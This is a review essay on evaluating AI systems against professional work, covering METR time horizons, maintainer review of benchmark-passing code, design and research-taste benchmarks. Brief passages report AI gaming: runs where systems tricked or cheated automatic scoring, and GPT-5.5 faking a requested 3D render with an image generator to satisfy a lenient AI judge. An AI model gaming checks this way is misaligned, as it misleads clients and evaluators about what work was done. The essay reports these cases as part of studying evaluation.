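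When Mazeika and colleagues built the RLI, they tried a detailed rubric for each project. They found that products could satisfy the rubric's items and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design, so they switched to judging each product as a whole.

Rubrics also affect which tasks get into a benchmark. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) has 11 tasks that require long written answers, and its builders included a task only if they could write a well-defined rubric for it. One legal rubric took over ten hours of expert effort. Requiring a rubric again selects for checkable tasks, though more difficult ones, and tends to leave out work that experts can recognise as good but cannot break down into rubric items.

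Tasks graded with rubrics can still be messy. Brand and Burnham describe APEX-Agents, in which an AI judge uses rubrics to grade work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each task comes with many files about unrelated clients, so the model has to find the relevant ones before it starts. The top score in February 2026 was 30%, although people needed only about two hours for the average task.

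### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a direct comparison between automatic marking and expert review. On shared projects, a programmer proposes a change to the code, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. Coding benchmarks usually replace the maintainer with tests, short programs that check whether the changed code behaves correctly.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, first compared test results with expert review on a small scale. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large software projects, and its code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had not implemented the main function correctly.

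The passing changes still had some value. METR estimated that a person could repair one in 26 minutes on average, whereas the original authors had needed 1.3 hours per task. But there were only four changes, the reviewers did not work on the projects, and they knew that the code came from an AI system.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) corrects for most of these weaknesses. Four maintainers of the projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The changes came from five models and addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

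The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers, all of which the projects had previously accepted. This time they accepted only 68%, which suggests that an AI system's rejections partly reflect how strict or inconsistent the reviewers are. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 points lower on average than the automatic tests' scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. The gap was 35 points before the adjustment, so nearly a third of it disappeared once METR held human work to the same standard.

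Maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests mainly because they did not solve the problem, broke other parts of the program, or were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases where its code did not properly fix the problem. With Claude Opus 4, more of the failures concerned only code quality, which improved with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's code quality was clearly weaker than that of the Anthropic models. A project's conventions are close to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, since newcomers pick up many of them from other people's comments.

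METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt each, while human programmers normally revise their work after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study is more than a year old.

Automatic tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that programmers write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR checked for this by showing maintainers some changes that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected solution in only one of 27 problems. On this benchmark at least, the tests wrongly passed solutions much more often than they wrongly rejected them.

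### Designs against award-winning work

Most of these tests compare AI with competent professional work. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) uses award-winning designs instead, with 100 posters from a competition for Germany, Austria and Switzerland and 303 works from the ADC Annual Awards, an international design prize. For each work, the researchers wrote a short brief that gave the purpose and left the appearance open. Six image models then produced one design per brief.

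The best model, ArtArk, outscored the award winners by 79.6 to 78.3 on posters and by 80.7 to 80.3 on the ADC works. The other five models scored lower than the winners on both sets. All six scored below the winners for originality, but ArtArk made up the difference with higher marks for qualities such as organisation and finish. Originality counted for 30% of the total. If it had counted for more than about 43% on posters, or 36% on the ADC works, ArtArk would have scored below the winners.

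An AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave all the scores, and no human designer judged the work. The model had also helped to write the briefs. It sometimes disagreed sharply with the juries. It gave 67 points to the award-winning poster for a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal, placing it behind all six AI versions. The jury may have been wrong about that poster, but the disagreement makes it hard to treat the model's scores as a measure of professional judgement. The winners were also at a disadvantage because the model saw only the first image on each work's official page, which might be a detail or a single frame from a film.

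The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI and adjusted it until its pass rate on older models matched the human evaluators'. The judge was then too lenient on newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can be fooled. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made the picture with an image generator instead and supplied a crude 3D model that did not match it. The picture was attractive enough to impress a grader who looked at nothing else.

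ArtArk's lead over the award winners is much smaller than errors of that size. ArtArk also shares its name with the online account that hosts the benchmark, which suggests a connection between the winning model and the people who ran the test. The originality result is more believable because it goes against any interest they have in ArtArk doing well, and it holds for all six models on both sets. Chen and colleagues suggest evaluations by designers as a next step. A blind comparison by people who had not seen the award-winning works before would be a much better test of whether ArtArk's designs are as good as those works.

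## Task length, checkable work and judgement in AI research

The results of tests like GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are hard to put on one scale because tasks as different as making a logo and making a spreadsheet have no common unit of difficulty. METR, the nonprofit that had maintainers review AI-written code, uses human working time as the unit. It gives each AI system a time horizon, the length of task in human working time that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

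Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its results bear most directly on whether AI systems can do AI research. AI companies have also begun to publish how their systems do on real research work, which can be compared with the benchmark results.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

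1. Skilled people with an average of about five years' relevant experience attempt each task against the clock. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure. Reviewers then look for runs in which the system tricked the program.
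3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes, α reflects how capable the system is, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, and each doubling of t lowers it by β. When p is 50%, the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the horizon is the t for which log₂ t equals α/β.

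Suppose an imaginary system's odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length (β = 0.69), and it gets these results:

| Human time | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The curve through these points crosses 50% at two hours, so the system has a two-hour horizon even though it attempted no two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only 30 minutes.

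A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which AI systems usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success at that length is an average, and a system's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted the same task repeatedly, all its runs had the same result 83% of the time, whereas a calculation based on human time alone predicted about 60%. Much of a task's difficulty for a particular system therefore depends on things other than its length.

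METR also requires the parts of a long task to depend on one another. It would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex program, where each repair reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A long time horizon is therefore some evidence of deep understanding as well as the ability to keep working.

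### Tasks that take a week

By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best systems. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set contained few very long tasks, and METR had guessed their human completion times more often than it had for shorter tasks. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

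On 20 November METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

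Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. By Cotra's account, horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, so they grew less than fourfold a year. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, but by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

These results are strong evidence that AI systems can handle more than short, separate questions. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour and independent between hours, a system that finishes half of all 40-hour tasks must have about a 98.3% chance of getting through each hour without one. It must either make very few serious mistakes or repair most of those it makes.

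### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

The same update included tasks from AI research that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. METR's employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

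Designing an evaluation tests research taste. The designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring, foresee how a system might score well without that ability, and judge whether the result would change anyone's mind. METR's researchers are well placed to judge the designs because they build evaluations for a living.

The zero means less if few human designs would have passed the same review. When METR had maintainers re-review human-written code that their projects had already accepted, they approved only 68% of it. A verdict of useful or not useful can also hide improvement, because a design that needs one more revision and a hopeless one both count as failures.

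Scoring philosophical arguments tests discernment. No later event will show which of two arguments about free will was better, so the reference standard has to come from people. A model may get a low score because it misses a flaw, or because it gives weight to different flaws than the readers who set the standard. A human baseline helps to separate these causes by showing how much people disagree with one another. But readers with the same education may share habits that have little to do with the quality of an argument.

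The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. Two tasks are too few to measure judgement across AI research. But METR reported them in the same update as the week-long horizon, so a general tendency there to underrate AI would not easily explain the contrast.

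### Does human time measure difficulty?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's earlier set of 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for AI from the results of all 26 systems, and estimated how difficulty rose with human time from the data instead of fixing the pattern in advance.

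The relationship was close to METR's straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that took people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that took two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

The correction mainly affects systems from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of them, the new estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. The estimates for the strongest systems barely change, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their curves predicted unseen results better than the straight line on all 12 measures, though for most individual systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

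Another flat stretch could matter more today. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the line may flatten or steepen beyond the lengths in the earlier set, which stopped at about 30 hours. A small improvement in a system would look large on the chart if week-long tasks are hardly harder for AI than day-long ones, and a large improvement would look small if they are disproportionately hard.

Outside software, how long a task takes people may not predict AI success well. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR that found only a weak relationship in tasks about understanding video, and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields, a time horizon would be a poor guide to which tasks a system can do.

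Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without converting it into time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. So METR's chart is perhaps best read as a record of overall ability on these tasks, with the hours as a rough guide to what that ability amounts to.

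The human times are uncertain too. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. It also leaves failed attempts out of the average. If one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up after eight, METR records four hours, which makes the task look easier for people than it was.

ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much such problems matter in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could actually be 17 or 92 hours.

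The doubling time was much more stable, moving by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every system's horizon shifts by that factor and the rate of growth stays the same. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. For now, METR's evidence on how fast AI is improving is better than its evidence that a system can do a week of a person's work.

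### Clean tasks and messy work

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR Graph* (2026), objected that METR's tasks are unrealistic. METR concedes much of this. It rates each task on 16 "messiness" factors that make work harder to define, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the earlier tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8. These tasks have automatic scoring, a clearly defined scope and little outside context. METR found that AI systems did worse on the messier tasks.

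The people METR times also lack context. METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who has worked on a project for years may do the same task much faster, because they know where everything is and what went wrong last time. METR says an eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean an AI system can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work.

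This objection affects the length of the horizons more than their growth. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though they started from different levels, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose horizons for messy work are 30 times shorter than for clean work but grow just as fast. Thirtyfold is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, messy work would be about a year and a half behind. This calculation assumes that the gap stays constant and that there are some successes to measure, but there are none on a task where no design was useful.

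### Records from inside the companies

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) reported how often its AI agents completed research tasks that its staff gave them. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

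These tasks are more realistic than METR's because somebody needed the result. But they are not a random sample of AI research, because researchers choose what to hand over, and their choices probably change as the agents improve. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement if staff started giving the agents harder work after March, and overstates it if they learned which requests to avoid.

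Google DeepMind reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Contributing could mean anything from correcting one sentence of a plan to rewriting half the code, so the 88% isn't a failure rate for AI. It shows how rarely the company lets a change through without human judgement, which depends on its policies as well as its models' abilities.

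Outsiders know less about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company and, according to press accounts, concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

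### From 26.7 hours to 12 minutes

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that the company records contradict METR's chart and the forecasts based on it. He converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons and compares them with the horizons he estimates from the companies' data. When he matches the models on both sides, the benchmark-based horizon at 80% success is 33 times the one from company data at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

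He puts the 80% horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If the matched comparison uses the same internal figures, the matched models had benchmark-based horizons of between six and seven hours.

The two figures measure hours slightly differently. METR times people who are new to the project, while a company's estimates probably refer to staff who know it well. If insiders would need only a third of the time, a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours becomes 2.2 hours and the ratio falls from 33 to 11. METR also scores work with a program, whereas a researcher may reject a result that technically works. Naam wants to draw attention to this second difference in what the figures measure.

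The choice of 80% also makes the gap larger. Some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing password or an idea that could not have worked. If one request in ten is impossible, the imaginary system's 50% horizon falls by a fifth, from two hours to 96 minutes, but its 80% horizon halves, from 30 minutes to 15. If one request in five is impossible, the system cannot reach 80% at any task length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument.

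Comparing the horizons at 50% success gives a much smaller ratio. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon would be about 2.4 hours on a curve like the imaginary system's. If METR's figure of a working week is also a 50% horizon, as its headline figures normally are, the ratio is about 17.

Naam's conversion from the Epoch index may also add to the gap. On the same imaginary curve, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 10 hours, but he uses 26.7 hours. Using 10 hours would lower the ratio from 133 to about 50. These figures are rough, because the real curves may be steeper or flatter.

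Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower than the forecasts, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October. The 46% figure suggests faster progress. On the imaginary curve, raising success on tasks of a fixed length from 23% to 46% takes about one and a half doublings of the horizon. Over the seven months from March to October, that is one doubling about every four and a half months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. The agents may have become much better at tasks they used to fail while remaining unreliable on easy ones, which would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to leave them unsupervised.

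Naam is right that nobody should read a week-long horizon as a week of unsupervised research. Even a ratio of 17 is large, and the comparison at 50% leaves out the work of finding the failures. But a lack of ability explains only part of the ratios of 33 and 41. They also reflect other factors, including differences in context and standards of acceptance, impossible requests, and the conversion between scales.

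### Is checkability the cause?

A common explanation for these gaps is that AI systems do well where a program can check the result and badly where it can't. A possible reason is that developers can use a quick, reliable check as a reward in reinforcement learning. The explanation also fits METR's update, in which models could finish a week of software work but could not design a useful evaluation.

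OpenAI's figures fit the checkability explanation less well. Code that serves models is fairly easy to check, because a programmer can run it and measure how fast it answers, yet the agents succeeded at only 25% of that work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which involves noticing that something is off. Differences in task length and difficulty may help explain the gap, and serving code may also have to fit into a large private system that the agents know little about.

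A researcher with access to METR's task data tested the explanation more directly in 2026. The researcher had GPT-5.4 explore METR's longer tasks and answer about 25 yes-or-no questions on each, such as whether a system could check its own score with little effort before submitting and whether known methods were enough to solve the task. The researcher then calculated how much better or worse four leading models did on each task than predicted from the time humans take to complete it. If checkability were the main cause, the models should have beaten the prediction on tasks where they could check their own work.

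The three properties that the researcher had picked in advance as most promising had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect was in the wrong direction. In a broader set of properties, the only one with a statistically significant effect in the expected direction was whether a system could solve the task by combining approaches it had already learned. That effect was barely significant, and on only one of three measures.

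As the researcher acknowledges, the test is seriously limited because a program scores every one of METR's tasks. The analysis therefore could not compare checkable work with uncheckable work, only tasks where the AI system could check its progress with tasks where it could not. GPT-5.4 may also have misjudged some tasks, and models scored zero on tasks where they cheated, even if they could have solved them. The result suggests that checkability does not explain differences among software tasks, but the larger contrast between software and research judgement remains untested.

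The researcher still believes that AI systems are much stronger on some kinds of task than others. They suspect that this depends on how closely a task resembles the training data and whether a system can reach the answer through a series of small improvements. Either could easily be mistaken for checkability, because developers find it easiest to build training tasks from work that a program can mark. If resemblance to the training data is the cause, systems could improve at messy research once developers found enough good examples of it, even if no program could mark the work.

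Whether work can be checked can also depend on how good the attempts are. Another researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a 2018 experiment in which two AI debaters argue about what digit an image shows. The debaters reveal pixels to a judge, which sees only six in total. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met.

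Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, so a pass-or-fail test would have shown a sudden breakthrough, even though the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so confused that an automatic check would have had almost nothing to mark, and the task would have looked uncheckable at the time. This was one task, and newer models may have read more about the original experiment. But METR could score its evaluation designs the same way, judging separately whether a design picks an ability worth measuring, prevents shortcuts and could be run at reasonable cost. If models are getting closer to a useful design, those scores should rise before METR's staff accept one.

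## Direct tests of research taste

Research taste is used for more than designing evaluations, the task on which no model satisfied METR's staff. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides it into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. For example, a team that might try to make a small language model write better Zulu has to decide whether that is worth a month's work, whether to start with more text or cleaner text, and whether a 1% improvement is real or luck.

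People still seem to choose the research problems at AI companies. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR risk assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

Several groups tested research taste directly in 2026. They scored it against three kinds of reference standard:

- **Outcomes.** Somebody carries out the experiment, and the result shows whether it was a good choice. This is the hardest standard to argue with, but it is expensive and only covers choices that somebody acts on.
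- **Later human choices.** The test compares a model's choices with what researchers went on to publish, or with where they published it. Such records are plentiful, but they include fashions and mistakes.
- **Expert preference.** Specialists say which proposal they think is better. This works for any proposal, but specialists often disagree.

### Experiments on a fixed budget

TasteVal tests how well researchers design and interpret experiments on problems that its makers chose. Jaffe and Sherburn keep its eight tasks secret so that the tasks don't end up in training data, but they published another task that they had decided not to use. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of uncleaned web text in nine languages and picks 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is how well that model predicts clean text, averaged over the languages.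 Zulu therefore counts as much as Chinese, although the collection has 12 million tokens of Zulu and 1.47 billion of Chinese. To score well, the researcher has to work out how strictly to filter each language and how often to repeat text in the scarce ones.

Jaffe and Sherburn separate taste from programming skill by splitting the work between two AI systems. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a chip widely used to train AI) and reports the numbers without interpreting them. Other AI systems reject any description so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions itself, and send back any report that includes suggestions about what to try next. The model under test reads each report and designs another experiment until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours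 have passed.

The expert baseline came from 24 people with relevant research experience, many from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, then directed the same coding agent on the same budget, designing and interpreting experiments without AI help. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline is harder to beat than a typical expert's result, particularly as each model's score is an average over six runs per task.

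### Twice as fast as the experts

The main measure in TasteVal is the compute multiplier, which is the chip time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needs to reach it. The score used is the lower of the two final scores. If the expert finishes with a score of 100 after 40 hours and the model passes 100 after 20, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. If the model takes all 40 hours to reach a score the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25.

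Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table shows some of them, and the last column gives each model's final score relative to the expert's.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
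| Best human attempt | 1 | | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost ($282 per run on average, against $9,123). The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers often differ between them by orders of magnitude. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months before December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) since then.

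The final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no such acceleration. The most likely date for a change of pace was again December 2025, but the change was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.12).

The two measures can differ this much because experiments bring diminishing returns. If the averages for Opus 5.5 described a single run, it would match the expert's final score after about 17 hours and improve on it by only 14% in the remaining 23. When scores rise this slowly late in a run, a slightly better researcher reaches the same score much sooner. The 2.3 is relevant to a laboratory that wants to reach a known level of performance faster, but the 1.14 is probably more relevant to one that wants results nobody has reached before.

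### What TasteVal leaves out

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with a reliable score that usually takes under ten minutes to compute. Real research projects seldom have such a score. To see how much this matters, they made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the model was told that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it. The multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the fall could be due to chance. No experts attempted the messy versions, so they might have slowed down as well.

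The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or just noise. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It still beat the baseline on average, so its other choices must have made up for this.

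Researchers define taste differently, and TasteVal fits some definitions better than others. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, define research taste as judging what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. Kanke defines it as judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the outcome. A model in TasteVal never chooses its problem, and it can correct a poor experiment with a better one an hour later. Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this. They call what they measure "experimental" taste and list the choice of problems among the things they leave out.

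Choosing well among known methods is a large part of what experienced researchers do, so it seems reasonable to call it one part of taste, though a sceptic could call it efficient tuning. An AI system sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined published methods. The experts' submissions were much the same, with 20% following an existing recipe, 72% combining known parts and 8% changing one of the parts.

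The definition of research taste matters for forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, in which better research taste speeds up AI progress, and the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the parts of taste they did not test, including the choice of problems, improve as fast as the part they tested.

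### Choosing a direction before the results are in

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also scores decisions by outcomes, but it tests one choice at a time. Its questions come from thousands of records of AI agents working on software and AI research tasks. Some questions use two attempts at the same task that went in different directions, only one of which succeeded. Others use an attempt in which the agent gave up on one approach and finished the task with another. The model reads the task and the record up to the point where the two directions split, then picks one without seeing what happened next.

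The test has 502 questions, 390 from software and 112 from AI research. Each model answers every question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and must be right both times, so random guessing scores 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. A model that always answered 46% of the questions correctly and guessed at random on the rest would score about the same, and would get about 73% right if it answered each question only once.

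The models averaged 62.3% accuracy when the record already contained a fact that ruled out one option, but 21.0%, slightly below chance, when the deciding evidence emerged only after substantial further work.

Pan and colleagues conclude that current models have limited taste, which is fair for the questions whose answer was already in the record. But if nothing in the record favours either direction, anyone would have to guess, and a wrong answer does not show bad judgement. The labels also depend on how particular attempts turned out, and a sensible decision can turn out badly. In a check of 100 questions, human reviewers who had read what happened agreed with the labels in 98.8% of their clear judgements. This supports the labels but does not show how often people would have chosen correctly before knowing the outcome.

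Extra reasoning made almost no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's score changed by 0.2 points between the lowest and highest reasoning settings. In TasteVal, by contrast, Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at low effort to 1.29 at maximum. Extra reasoning probably helps more when the model can use it to plan an experiment and learn from the result.

Models can also learn to choose better at decision points. Pan and colleagues trained a model on the reasoning of a teacher that already had the right direction. The trained model then chose better on unfamiliar tasks and completed more software tasks from start to finish.

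### Comparing proposals with the papers people wrote

IdeaTaste includes the choice of problem. Zhong and colleagues collected the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (AI models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. AI agents searched these collections and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The team then compared the proposals with the papers that researchers in the same areas published between January and August 2026.

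Citation matching measures whether the proposals build on the same earlier work as the papers. For each pair of a proposal and a paper, it divides the number of sources both cite by the number at least one cites. If a proposal and a paper each cite 20 sources and have eight in common, the overlap is 8 ÷ 32, or 25%. The method finds the closest paper for every proposal and the closest proposal for every paper, averages each set of overlaps, and combines the two averages so that the score is high only if both are. A thousand proposals on one narrow topic would score low because most papers would have no close proposal.

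Idea matching compares what the documents propose to do. A language model summarises each abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model checks each paper against the five most similar proposals for a match under each heading. Rare matches count for more. If a fraction p of the human-written papers match another human-written paper under a heading, that heading has a weight of −log₂ p. Among the papers on world models, about 25% shared a problem with another paper and about 7% shared an approach, so matching a paper's approach counts for almost twice as much as matching its problem (weights of about 3.8 and 2).

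Researchers in the same area mostly do different things, so even the human papers matched one another only slightly, at 16% to 21% on citations and 11% to 14% on ideas. Zhong and colleagues treat these figures as the human level. The AI proposals reached about 26% of that human level on citations and 18% on ideas.

The human level benefits from scale, because in the larger areas each paper could match any of thousands of others, while a typical set of AI proposals contained only 300. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had two models generate as many proposals as there were papers. The scores rose a little but levelled off far below the human level.

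The AI proposals were much closer to the papers in the problems they addressed than in their approaches. The method in one 2026 paper, for example, adapts a world model to a changing environment by updating a small set of added parameters. An AI proposal addressed the same problem but left the model unchanged and had it look up stored observations. This is scored as a match on the problem and a miss on the approach, regardless of which approach would work better.

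### Does matching a community measure quality?

In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues explain that they use "taste" descriptively, to mean the choices a community made, and that a high match does not by itself imply better research. In the main text, they go further and conclude, relying on a blinded review, that low matching reflects a deficit in taste and not just a difference in preference.

Eleven reviewers with experience of judging papers rated 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which was which. On a 100-point scale, the papers averaged 49.5 overall and the proposals 38.5. The gap was four points for presentation and 20 for the chance of success. The gap was widest for proposals that matched no paper, which suggests that those were mostly weaker ideas rather than good ones that researchers had overlooked.

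The 20-point gap in expected success is probably too large, because reviewers read each document's abstract, and the abstract of a finished paper, unlike that of a proposal, usually reports that the method worked. Blinding was also only partly successful. Reviewers labelled the proposals as AI-written 86% of the time and the papers 39%, and anyone with a low opinion of AI research could have marked down the documents they thought were AI-written.

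The results for individual models are stronger evidence against treating a match as a sign of quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas and received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received the highest rating of the six, 46.9, close to the average for the papers. The review included only 16 proposals from each model, but the pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if matching measured quality. Vague proposals may be easier to match, which could explain the result.

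The six models Zhong and colleagues used were Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon. These did not include the strongest models of the time or any that beat the TasteVal baseline. The 18% therefore does not measure the best AI systems, though a stronger model would not necessarily have matched more human ideas, given how well Llama 4 Scout did.

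### Learning from what journals accepted

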